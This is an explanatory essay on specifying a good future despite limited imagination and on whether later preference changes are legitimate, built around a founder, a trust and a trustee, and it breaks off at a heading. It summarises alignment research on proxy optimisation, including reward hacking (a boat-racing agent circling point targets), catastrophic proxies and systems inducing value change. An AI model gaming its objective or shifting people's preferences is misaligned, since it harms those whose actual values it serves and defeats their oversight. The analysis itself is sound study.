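# Specifying a good future with limited imagination, and judging later changes of preference

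## The two questions and the ideas they need

Specifying a good future means deciding in advance what a person, an institution or a machine should try to bring about. People do this when they write wills and constitutions, and engineers do it when they give an automatic system an objective. It is hard because the writers can imagine only a small part of what is possible, and because later readers may not share their preferences.

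Suppose a founder owns land beside a river and wants a good town there. She puts the land and an endowment into a trust and writes instructions for a trustee, who will shape the town for a hundred years. While she lives, she can answer the trustee's questions and amend the instructions, and after her death a line of successors can do the same. She knows she wants clean water, houses that a labourer can afford and a square where people meet, but she cannot picture the best town the land could hold, which may contain trades, buildings and ways of living together that nobody has thought of. Over the century, she and her successors will change their minds about many things.

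Her position raises two questions. Does her limited imagination also limit how good a town she can specify? And when the preferences of the people in charge have changed since she wrote, do the new preferences still represent what she wanted, or do they corrupt it?

Both questions arise where the founder's instructions have gaps, because she must leave what she cannot imagine to later judgement, which may have changed. Suppose that in year forty the trustee could build something she never considered. The only people he can ask have the preferences of year forty. If she forbids him to ask them, he must rely on instructions written without that possibility in mind. If she tells him to follow whatever answer he gets, the town's future will depend on what her successors want by then, whether or not they have good reasons for wanting it.

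Economists know the first half of this difficulty from the study of contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects the reasons why contracts leave gaps. Some gaps are oversights, and some remain because closing them would take more thought and drafting than the parties want to do. Others are deliberate, because parties who expect to learn more later may leave a term open for renegotiation or for an adjudicator who will have better information. A founder who leaves matters to her successors is doing something similar. In the economists' account, the advantage of leaving a term open is that the adjudicator will know more, but the founder also has to consider what her successors will want.

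Her instructions are a specification, which here means anything an agent writes down or sets up to determine which future others aim for. It can be a description ("three bridges"), a test ("clean water within ten minutes' walk of every house") or a procedure ("ask my successors every ten years"). The principal, initially the founder, is the person or agent whose preferences the specification should serve.

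### Preference, value and utility

A preference is a ranking of two alternatives. The founder prefers a bridge to a ferry if she ranks the bridge higher. Disciplines use the term differently, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, distinguish being disposed to choose one thing over another, liking it, and judging it better all things considered. Many economists have treated talk of preference as shorthand for patterns of choice. Strohmaier and Messerli (2024), in *Preference Change*, reply that redescribing behaviour cannot explain it, and they treat preferences as mental states that cause choices. That reading suits the founder's case because it allows that, when she is tired, she might choose something she does not prefer.

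Values are more general than preferences. A value is a standard, such as health, beauty or fairness, that gives someone reasons for ranking things as she does, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from such reasons. The founder values neighbourliness and therefore prefers narrow streets to broad ones. If she learns that narrow streets spread fire, she may stop preferring them but still value neighbourliness. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), which reviews psychological and economic work on preferences, describes values as the most abstract of four layers. The others are momentary wants, goals that serve as means, and long-term commitments tied to a person's identity. The layers can conflict, as when a successor wants to spend the endowment on a festival this summer but also wants to be someone who hands it on whole.

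A utility function U assigns numbers to outcomes so that U(A) ≥ U(B) exactly when the agent ranks A at least as high as B. When outcomes are uncertain, the standard theory ranks options by expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the founder rates a harbour at 30 if river trade comes and −10 if it does not, and rates the bare bank at 0. If she puts the chance of trade at 0.3, the harbour's expected utility is 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × (−10) = 2. This is higher than 0, so she prefers to build.

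A function like this can represent the founder's preferences only if they meet certain conditions. One is transitivity: if she ranks A above B and B above C, she ranks A above C. Another is completeness, which means that for every pair of alternatives, she either prefers one or ranks them equally. Her preferences are incomplete because she has no ranking of towns she has never conceived of. Even among those she can conceive of, she may be unable to say whether a safe town with a curfew is better than, worse than or as good as a freer one with more crime. Her utility function over all possible towns is therefore an idealisation that the trustee cannot consult.

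She is a bounded agent, with limited knowledge, computation and imagination, like every human being and every real machine. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues point out in *Preference Change* that most models of rational action assume that all possible states and actions are defined in advance and that preferences change only when beliefs do. Neither assumption holds for her. Their formal model lets a preference ranking change when an unforeseen possibility comes to light, and also when there is no measurable change of belief.

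### Conceiving, judging and stating a test

Three abilities affect how well the founder can specify a town: conceiving of an outcome, judging it when somebody shows it to her, and stating a test that picks it out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write that people who draft contracts may lack nearly the same abilities. They may be unable to imagine every state of the world, to evaluate the best action in each, or to describe states and actions unambiguously.

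A person may be able to judge an outcome she could not have imagined, or imagine one she cannot judge. Suppose an architect shows the founder a glass-roofed street full of trees. She would never have thought of it, but she sees at once that it is better than anything on her list. Her list left it out because of her imagination limit, the bound set by which outcomes she can conceive of. In contrast, she can describe a town without private land in detail and still not know whether she would think it good. This is her evaluation limit, the bound set by how well she can judge an outcome once someone shows it to her. How tight this limit is depends partly on how she is shown the outcome. She learns less from a sketch than from a scale model, and less from a model than from living there for a year.

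The founder knows a lively square when she sees one, but stating a test for it is a different matter. Liveliness is an attribute, one feature of the world that she cares about. Her instructions need words that a stranger can apply, so she writes that at least two hundred people should be in the square at noon. A long enough bread queue would meet that requirement without making the square lively. Her head count is a proxy, a stated objective that stands in for what she cares about. Ordinary commercial agreements have the same problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to pay $200 for a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday, which looks complete but leaves out what the parties would want if a hurricane destroyed the crop.

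A test can also cover cases that nobody has imagined. "Nobody falls ill from the water" applies to towns that the founder has never pictured. But a clear test can still be hard to apply. Someone could prefer road networks on which a round trip through every stop costs less than a given sum, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that checking a plan against that preference would generally take a great deal of computation. The check involves the travelling salesperson problem, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

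### Why preferences change

Strohmaier and Messerli separate derived preferences, which rest on other preferences together with beliefs, from fundamental ones, which no other preference grounds or justifies. Learning a fact typically changes a derived preference. If a survey persuades the founder that the chance of river trade is 0.2 rather than 0.3, the expected utility of her harbour falls to 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × (−10) = −2, and she now prefers the bare bank. What she ultimately wants has not changed. Information can also cause a new preference without justifying it. In one of their examples, a sociable person loses the taste for company after a letter brings news of a death. The news changes the preference much as an illness might.

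Reflection changes preferences without any new fact. The founder has promised schooling to every child but has planned a school that only the upper town can reach. When she reads the two clauses together, she no longer wants the exception. Preferences can also change by decision, when an agent sets out to acquire a new one. A successor who finds the town's choral singing dull joins the choir to come to love it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count such voluntary changes separately from learning and reflection, and their example is a person who practises an art form to appreciate it better.

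Preferences also adapt to circumstances. The river becomes too dirty for swimming, and after twenty years the townspeople say they prefer the baths. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum drew attention to how people come to want what is available to them. People's own choices can also change their preferences. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people came to think better of an option after choosing it and worse of the one they had turned down, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain.

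Another agent or a system can also cause a preference to change, which is called an induced change. For example, the trustee circulates a newsletter praising the buildings he finds cheapest to maintain, and within a few years the successors admire them. An induced change need not be intended or involve anything underhand. Kanwal and Tran's examples of practices that shape preferences on purpose include moral education, public health campaigns, and online platforms' selection of what people see. Even a questionnaire can induce a change, since the wording of a question affects the preference that someone reports.

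The remaining kind of change is drift, in which the preference itself changes cumulatively over time, but not on the basis of any reason, evidence or decision. For example, each generation of successors might like slightly taller houses than the last, though nobody argues for height and no new fact favours it. After a century, the town wants towers that would have appalled the founder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that preferences altered in this way are no better informed than the earlier ones, but that claim needs its own argument. "Drift" is also used more loosely. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) attributes changes of value to "cultural drift, generational change, or abrupt shifts in environmental conditions", and the first two could easily include learning and persuasion.

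Noise is not a change of preference at all. It is random variation in answers or choices around a preference that stays the same. The usual model in machine learning, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better one. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the agent comes ever closer to always choosing the best. For two options this gives

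P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(A) − U(B)))).

If the founder rates lime trees one unit above plane trees and β is 1, she will ask for lime trees about 73% of the time and plane trees the other 27%. A trustee who asked her on two different mornings and got different answers might well conclude that she had changed her mind, even though her ratings were the same.

Real answers vary about this much, even over short periods. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked some 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and every session included the same six comparisons. On average, they changed their response to a repeated comparison around 6 to 20 per cent of the time. Some of those switches may have been real changes of mind.

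Knowing what caused a change does not settle whether the new preference has the authority to represent the principal. The change is legitimate if it does and a corruption if it does not. The successor who joined the choir and the successors whom the newsletter won over may end up equally content, so contentment alone cannot distinguish legitimate change from corruption. One candidate test is endorsement, an agent's approval of a preference or of the process that produced it. Another uses idealised values, the values that the founder would hold after some stated improvement, such as more information or longer reflection. The founder could also try to exclude every later preference by making her instructions impossible to amend. That would cause lock-in, where nobody can revise the values in force, whatever they learn later.

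### Where the questions arose

Philosophers came to the second question through prudence, people's concern for their own futures. Prudence is simplest when a person's preferences stay the same. Laurie Ann Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses events, such as the birth of a first child, that may change the preferences a person would have used to judge them, and whether anyone can rationally choose such an event based on how much she will value it. Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) examines how a person should weigh the preferences of her past, present and future selves.

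Economists long tended to deny that fundamental tastes change. Strohmaier and Messerli discuss the best-known argument for this view, made by George Stigler and Gary Becker in 1977. Stigler and Becker explained fashion by a constant desire for social distinction, which different goods satisfy at different times. On that account, a successor who turns against the founder's painted shopfronts still wants social distinction, but painted shopfronts no longer provide it. If every change of taste had this form, the second question would largely be whether the successors had their facts right. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that such explanations need extra assumptions, which may be as arbitrary as the changes of taste they replace. They add that some causes, such as heroin, act directly on the nervous system that preferences depend on.

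Both questions came up in alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems act as people actually want, when researchers considered how to give goals to a powerful system. The post series *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* requires that AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. The founder's trustee could also fail in either way. He could use his newsletter to change the town's values illegitimately, or he could hold the town to a text that everyone has good reason to revise.

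Earlier work on reward functions also dealt with the limits of imagination. A reward function defines a learning system's goal by assigning a number to each combination of situation and action. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to spin in circles around the targets that earned points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such errors as routine and largely unavoidable, because designers cannot think of everything. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same point about language models. A complete contract with such a model would need a correct reward for every possible pair of input and output, and real applications are too complex for anyone to generate all those rewards.

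## Describing the future directly, and what omissions cost

The most direct way for the founder to specify a good town is to list what matters to her and tell the trustee to bring about as much of it as he can. But her list will leave things out. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that people who write objectives very often omit something they care about. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, forgot to exclude his food, and starved.

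Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when a small omission can do more than a small amount of harm. In those cases, a list with nine of the ten things that matter may produce a town that is worse than one that is good in nine respects and ordinary in the tenth.

### A model of an incomplete list

In their model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the human cares about. Her utility U rises whenever one attribute rises and the rest stay the same. A constraint function C represents scarcity. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, and C also rises with every attribute, so increasing one attribute uses resources that could have gone to another. Each attribute i has a minimum value, b_i.

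The human cannot act on the world herself, so she works through a robot. She can tell it about only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. It receives a proxy utility function that depends only on those J attributes and increases with each of them. The robot then changes the world step by step, always through feasible states, and moves the proxy towards its highest achievable value. The model does not otherwise restrict the robot's behaviour. In the town, the founder is the human and the trustee is the robot.

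By Theorem 1, if the state settles at some final point, every unnamed attribute is at its floor there. Suppose the town has settled, but the cleanliness of the river, which the founder forgot to name, is still above its floor. The trustee could let the river get slightly dirtier. Since C rises with every attribute, this would free some resources for slightly more trade, which she did name. The proxy would go up, because it depends on trade and not on the river. The town was therefore not in the highest-scoring state, so it could not have settled. The same argument applies to every unnamed attribute.

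This need not be a disaster. If the dirtiest the river can get is still drinkable, the founder may be content. Theorem 2 states when she will not be. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe optimisation as u-costly if pushing the proxy to its highest value always brings true utility down to u or lower. (Where the proxy never settles and only keeps approaching its highest value, utility need only keep returning to about that level.) They prove that the following two statements are equivalent:

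- For every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact, which means closed and bounded.
- For every number u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy on fewer than L attributes, and every unnamed attribute k, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever the floor b_k is below B.

Compactness here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. When that holds, one of the acceptable states (those with utility of at least u) scores highest on the proxy. From that state, the trustee can lower an unnamed attribute to raise a named one, provided that the unnamed attribute's floor is low enough. The result scores higher than every acceptable state, so any state that maximizes the proxy must be unacceptable. This is true for any u, however low, so the loss can be arbitrarily large, but only if some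 unnamed attribute can fall arbitrarily far.

Diminishing returns make the set compact if U and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and if each further unit of any attribute uses at least some fixed positive amount of resources. Returns diminish in this sense when each attribute's sensitivity never rises, and tends to zero, as the attribute grows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as (∂U/∂s_i)/(∂C/∂s_i), the utility gained per unit of resource used on it.

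An example with two attributes, not taken from the paper, shows how the loss becomes unlimited. Let utility be trade plus river quality, with negative numbers for pollution, and let the resource limit be e^trade + e^river ≤ 2. The town starts with both at 0, and the founder names only trade. Trade can never exceed ln 2, about 0.693. When the trustee has raised it to 0.69, river quality has fallen to −5.1. Raising trade to 0.693 lowers river quality to −8.1. He will keep sacrificing river quality for small gains in trade as long as the river can get worse.

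### The town with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their theorems with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four values. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the system's objective, because these are easier to measure than well-being. In their simulation, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls.

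The same formula applies to the town if the four attributes are trade, housing, the river and neighbourliness. The figures below are calculated from the formula, not taken from the paper, with the added assumption that no attribute can fall below zero. The founder names trade and housing and weights them equally, in a town that is poor in both and rich in the other two.

| Stage | Trade | Housing | River | Neighbourliness | Utility |
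|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6.78 | 6.78 | 17.6 |
| Highest utility | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Back to the starting utility | 6.78 | 6.78 | 2 | 2 | 17.6 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

If the trustee shifts resources evenly, the town improves from 17.6 to 20 and then declines to 14.1. While the town is improving, the founder would have good reason to think her list was a good one. She can't tell from the proxy when to stop him, because trade and housing are still rising when the town begins to decline.

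If the list names J of the four attributes, each named attribute ends at 10/√J and the others at zero, so utility ends at 10√J. That gives 10 for one named attribute, 14.1 for two, 17.3 for three and 20 for all four. Even a list of three leaves this town slightly worse off than it was at the start. A town that started with 1 of each attribute, and so a utility of 4, would gain even from a list of one.

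The floor at zero keeps these losses finite. For the loss to be unlimited, as in Theorem 2, an unnamed attribute would have to keep freeing resources as it sank below zero. That can't happen when resource use depends on the square of each attribute, since −3 uses as much as 3. In this version of the town, the founder loses a share of what was possible by omitting attributes. If she names J of the L attributes, she gets √(J/L) of the maximum, so naming four out of a hundred gets her a fifth of it. How serious that is depends on how good the best possible town would be.

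### Lists that are complete but wrong

Listing every attribute that matters may not solve the problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model covers only proxies that leave attributes out. A proxy might instead respond to every attribute, but in a simpler way than the human's values do. Cross and colleagues studied such proxies and found conditions under which some are catastrophic, meaning that enough optimising power drives human value to its lowest possible level.

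They also give a small example in which one wrong rating is enough to cause a catastrophe. An agent controls two switches at a railway junction, so there are four possible outcomes. The humans rate them 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a crash. An agent that agrees about the first three but rates the crash at 1 will cause the crash. More generally, when the humans rate no outcome as perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass any test that tolerates a wrong rating of even one outcome. These proofs show that bad proxies can pass the test, but not how often training or careful drafting would produce one.

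Some errors are more predictable. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that gives a little credit for something useful only as a means. In its main example, reaching the real goal earns a large reward but commits the agent to a long time in an ordinary state afterwards. If the proxy gives even a twentieth of that reward for being at an intermediate goal, the agent gets the most proxy reward on average by staying there for good. A founder who listed "a healthy endowment" beside clean water and schools could end up with a trustee who saves the money and builds nothing. Her evaluation limit is another source of error.

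### How much the author would have to say

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study the total amount of information that a safe specification needs. A designer has a true reward function r*, which gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1. She sends an agent a message, from which it derives a proxy reward function r̂. The agent knows how its actions lead to outcomes, and it chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both functions are consequentialist objectives in the paper's sense, because they score only outcomes and ignore how the agent reached them.

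The mutual information I(r*; r̂) is the number of bits of information the proxy gives about the true reward. If the message is k bits long, then k ≥ I(r*; r̂), because all of that information must come through the message, which can carry at most k bits. Twenty yes-or-no answers, for instance, can distinguish at most about a million possible sets of values. So if a safe proxy must contain a great deal of information about what the founder wants, no short document can specify it, however well she writes. The bound is almost the same when the length of the message varies with its content and k is the average length.

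Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best expected reward from a policy chosen with no information about the world or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies on the floor, useless but harmless. The primordial value, V̄, is the best expected reward when an agent knows the world perfectly but pursues a goal chosen without any such information. A superintelligent robot with a random goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal, and almost certainly not to suit anyone else. They set a safety threshold V† between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of true reward in the primordial case. A useless machine would meet this threshold, and any performance below it counts as catastrophic.

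Their main theorem gives the price of staying above the threshold:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent aiming at it could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. D(x, y) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, x log(x/y) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − y)), which grows as y shrinks towards zero. The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that what an agent can bring about is independent of which outcomes are good. It also assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment.

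Roughly, D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, and 1/p is the number of safe outcomes needed as a contingency plan. The founder cannot describe only one good town, because the river, the soil or the neighbours may make it impossible to build. She needs to add alternatives until the list almost certainly contains a town that the trustee can build.

The size of the bound depends heavily on the numbers. If V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001 and p is one in a million, then D is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, the length of an ordinary novel. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger quantities for an agent that maintains a company's software, where an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. Specifying one outcome could take terabytes, they suggest, and the contingency plan might need millions or billions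 of outcomes. But D depends on the bits needed to find some safe record, which are far fewer than the bits in the record if safe records are common. Their conclusion therefore relies on safe outcomes being extremely rare among all conceivable ones and on each being hard to attain.

A more encouraging result by the same authors, Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that is penalised for departing from the best uninformed policies, so that it optimises only gently. However few bits the designer can send, some proxy within that limit and some positive level of optimisation will let the agent do better than V₀. The result requires only that there be finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in how well they turn out. A founder with a short list could benefit from a trustee who used it to choose among a few ordinary plans for a town, even if the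 same list would lead to disaster when used by a trustee who searched every possible plan. The theorem does not give the right level of optimisation or guarantee a large gain, and limiting the trustee also limits what he can achieve.

### Where the assumptions may fail

Theorem 1 assumes that every attribute competes for resources, but in practice some attributes help produce others. If merchants avoid a town that smells, a trustee who wants trade will keep the river fairly clean even if nobody tells him to. He will stop once a cleaner river brings no more trade, and he has no such reason to provide company for the old, which brings in no trade. Omissions therefore do the least harm when the forgotten attribute helps produce something on the list, but this protection tends to disappear as optimisation becomes more extreme.

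The information bound assumes that outcomes have unrelated rewards. This is plainly false of towns, since two towns that differ by one lamp post are about equally good. Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups whose members all have the same reward. The formula is the same, except that p becomes the chance of attaining some member of a group. They argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That may hold for narrow groups, but a group as broad as "towns where nobody falls ill from the water" will contain an attainable member in almost any environment, so 1/p is close to 1. How much generalisation helps the founder therefore depends on whether what she cares about divides into a few broad groups or a huge number of narrow ones.

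Both models also assume an optimiser that gives no weight to what its instructions leave out. A human trustee would be unlikely to poison the river just because the founder forgot to mention it. Some researchers make a similar reply to the whole argument. They argue that language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing and represent ordinary human concepts, including what people value, in great detail. An author could then refer to "a good town" without listing everything in it, and the model would supply the clean river she forgot. In the terms of Marklund and colleagues, the writing the model learned from would be part of the message.

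The reply is strong against ordinary omissions, the things most people would mention if asked, but other difficulties remain. A system can represent what people value without pursuing it, just as a trustee might know that the founder loved the river and still be paid by the volume of trade. Someone therefore has to make the learned concept the system's objective. What people write about their values may also differ from what they want. A reward function learned from human choices is still a proxy, and Marklund and colleagues explicitly include such functions in their results. Finally, recalling what one author forgot is different from supplying an attribute that nobody has yet conceived. A learned model may extend recorded values to such cases, but that extension is a new judgement on the founder's behalf.

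Another response is to restrict the trustee's side effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility if the robot holds every unnamed attribute constant and the proxy values the named ones exactly as the human would with the unnamed ones at their present levels. But the robot would have to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has told it about. The restriction can also prevent any improvement. In the four-attribute town, keeping the river and neighbourliness at 6.78 each takes 92 of the 100 units of resource together, and trade and housing at 2 each already make the best use of the remaining 8, so the town would stay at 17.6.

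### Updating the list

The condition that the proxy is independent of the environment assumes that the designer writes everything down in advance. If the founder could see what the river and the soil allow before she wrote, she would not need plans for a million towns that can never exist. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest updating the proxy as the agent works. The designer can respond to what she sees, and the agent can ask her about outcomes it is unsure of or learn her wishes from the environment. They do not establish when this would prevent catastrophe.

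Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a partial answer. In an extended version of their model, the human checks the state of the world at regular intervals and either sends the robot a proxy or switches it off. This doesn't help without further assumptions. The robot might slightly increase a named attribute while destroying a vast amount of an unnamed one before the human could react, so the safest policy is to switch it off at once and gain nothing. They therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers unnamed attributes only to put the freed resources into named ones.

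The human then names the J attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment, meaning those where a small increase would benefit her most. As long as the state stays close to where it was, any gain in this proxy also increases her utility. Before the state moves too far, she looks again and revises the list. Repeating this guarantees steady improvement until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, provided she checks often enough relative to how fast the robot changes the world. If the robot also holds the unnamed attributes constant, and she names the most and the least sensitive attributes each time, the process converges to the best feasible state.

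In the town, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s). At the start it is 0.25 for trade and housing and about 0.07 for the river and neighbourliness, so the founder names trade and housing. Suppose she next looks when trade and housing have risen to 6 and the other two have fallen to 3.74. Utility has by then peaked at 20 and dropped to 19.5, and the river and neighbourliness are now the more sensitive pair. She names them instead, and the town moves back towards a level of 5 for each attribute. If she had kept naming trade and housing, utility would have fallen to 14.1.

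This remedy relies more on the founder's judgement than on her imagination. She never has to describe the best town or send more than two names at a time, but she does have to notice that the river has become scarce and know how much she minds. She may come to miss something she would never have thought to list. The human in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can do this easily because her utility function covers all L attributes from the beginning, and her only difficulty is conveying them to the robot. A real founder might not notice a loss until it was too late to reverse. She also needs a trustee who does not interfere with her power to revise the list.

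The guarantee also assumes that the utility function U stays the same, so that whoever revises the list in year forty ranks towns as the founder did in year one. Suppose her successors have stopped caring about neighbourliness. Following the procedure faithfully, they end up with a town that has 5.77 each for trade, housing and the river, and zero for neighbourliness. By their standard this is the best town possible on the land, at 17.3. The founder would also rate it at 17.3, but she would have rated the best possible town at 20. The procedure runs the same way whether the successors have learned that neighbourliness was worth less than she believed, in which case the updates have corrected her mistake, or their preferences have merely drifted, in which case the updates have removed something she wanted.

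## How far the best imaginable future may fall short

Suppose the founder's list of instructions is complete, the trustee follows it faithfully, and her successors never change their minds. The town built on her land is then the best she can imagine. How much she has lost depends on how much better the best possible town would have been.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) conclude that humanity's future could be free of every familiar evil and still miss most of the value within reach. In the same series, MacAskill (2025, *Better Futures*) gives a rough estimate that if humanity avoids catastrophe this century, we should expect a future less than a tenth as good as the best feasible ones.

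### Measuring the gap with gambles

"A tenth as good" needs a unit, and Moorhouse and MacAskill define one using gambles. They assign the value 0 to human extinction without a morally valuable successor, and 1 to the best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, according to a well-informed view of the probabilities. Any other future F has the value p if getting F for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and probability 1 − p of extinction. A future worth more than 0.5 is "mostly great", and one worth more than 0.9 is a "eutopia". These values are defined only for someone whose ranking of gambles meets the conditions of expected utility theory, including completeness, which the founder's preferences lack.

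On her scale, 0 could be the bare riverbank and 1 the best feasible town. If the town she pictures is worth 0.4, then a coin toss between the best town and the bare riverbank, worth 0.5, is better than getting her own town for certain. She can think the gamble is better and still think it wrong to risk other people's homes on it.

The essay's main example is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all extremely happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial minds suffer very little. Like the founder's town, it is a familiar place with the faults removed. Many people would rate it well above 0.5.

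### Faults that nobody notices

History gives some reason for doubt. Most people since the rise of agriculture have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or ranks fixed by birth, and often even the victims did not see that these were wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe several ways in which a rich and contented society could make equally serious errors.

A future could fall short because of a mistake about well-being. Today, the main theories of well-being largely agree that things like money, education and health improve a life. A civilisation that could design minds would have to choose between the theories. It might create beings who feel constant bliss but have no knowledge, friendship or growth. If those goods matter in themselves, it would miss out on almost all the value it could have had. A civilisation of striving artists would miss out on as much if only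 pleasure matters.

People might own digital minds as they own software now, which could be a grave wrong even if the minds enjoyed their work. If these minds could vote, they might multiply until they outvoted everyone else, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance. A liberal society might also ban the most valuable goods because they seemed unnatural. Or it might stay too small, even though none of its members had cause to complain. If extra happy lives make the world better, a society that never leaves its solar system gives up nearly all the value it could have created.

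Some of these examples are opposite mistakes, so no society could make them all at once. They support the claim that no future is safely great on every reasonable moral view, but they do not show that the founder's picture is wrong by her own standards. MacAskill suggests that someone who rejects objective moral facts can replace "the correct view" with the preferences she would have after ideal reflection. The gap is then between the founder's picture and what she would favour after such reflection, and its size depends partly on how her preferences would change.

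### Multiplying instead of adding

A single fault can ruin a future if the things that matter multiply each other's value. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a simple model in which the value of a future is the product of N factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1:

V = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_N.

Suppose the founder's town scores 0.8 on each of five factors. Its value is their product, 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. With ten such factors, it would be about 0.11. With five equal factors, each must be about 0.87 for the value to reach 0.5, and about 0.98 for it to reach 0.9. One very low score lowers the value more than several middling ones. In the essay's example, the scores are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. They average 0.78, but their product is 0.021. Without the 0.03, the product would be 0.71.

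The four-attribute town discussed earlier lost less because its attributes were added. It still scored 14.1 out of 20 with no clean river and no neighbourliness. If the attributes had been multiplied, it would have scored zero.

Moorhouse and MacAskill then draw each factor's score at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. For five factors, the expected value is 1/32, or about 0.03. Few futures in this model would be mostly great. The following figures are calculated from the model and do not appear in the essay. The 99.99th percentile is a product of about 0.64. A mostly great future needs half of that, about 0.32, and only some 0.6% of the random futures reach it. The founder's five scores of 0.8 would just qualify, because the threshold is based on 0.64 rather than on a perfect score, which is not feasible.

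The result depends on the factors being independent. If all five scores were always equal, about 13% of futures would be mostly great. The result also depends on each factor being able to destroy nearly all the value. Moorhouse and MacAskill point to people whose lives go well except for chronic pain or severe depression, and whose overall well-being may be closer to the median than to the best. The assumption is plausible for pain, but it is less plausible that dull architecture would make a happy, free town nearly worthless. The model leaves open the moral question of which goods multiply.

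### Trying to picture something better

The founder might try to narrow the gap by working harder to imagine a good future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, once pressed the economist Robin Hanson to say what Hanson would do with unlimited power. Hanson said he would be very careful and ask for advice, but he wanted to wait before deciding what advice he would give himself.

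Yudkowsky had long avoided the question too, by planning to have a superintelligent machine answer it. He still favoured that plan, but came to think it suspicious to claim a reliable procedure for answering a question while having no idea how to answer it, because someone with such a procedure should be able to start carrying it out. He expected the first attempts to be poor, like an ape's idea that human intelligence would be useful for getting bananas. But he thought trying would show people how much information even their simple wishes contain.

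Hanson objected that people should work out their preferences in most detail for the situations they think most likely. Another critic said that anyone with unlimited power would have such different knowledge and beliefs that her present wishes would not predict what she would do. A third disputed Yudkowsky's claim that a future without precise steering would contain almost no value, arguing that the present has some value even though nobody has steered history precisely. This last objection shows only that an unsteered future can be better than nothing, and such a future could still be far worse than a precisely steered one.

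Hanson's objection counts against detailed blueprints, but imagining an extreme case can still test an aim. One defender of the exercise described somebody who believes the meaning of life is to move west. If he considers the land hundreds of miles to the west and finds he wouldn't like it there, he should ask why he wanted to go west.

People can reject a good future even when they picture it accurately. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky imagines Benjamin Franklin arriving in the early 21st century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. The founder might react to the best possible town in the same way and reject it. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky argues that descriptions of utopia tend to go badly because they sound dull without conflict, homogeneous because it is hard to describe people living in very different ways,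 and alien when they depart too far from the present.

People can overrate familiar improvements. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to the hedonic treadmill, in which people expect some attainable good to make life nearly perfect, then get it and want more. If the founder overrates the next improvement and recoils from stranger ones, she will underestimate the gap.

### Valuing what one has not experienced

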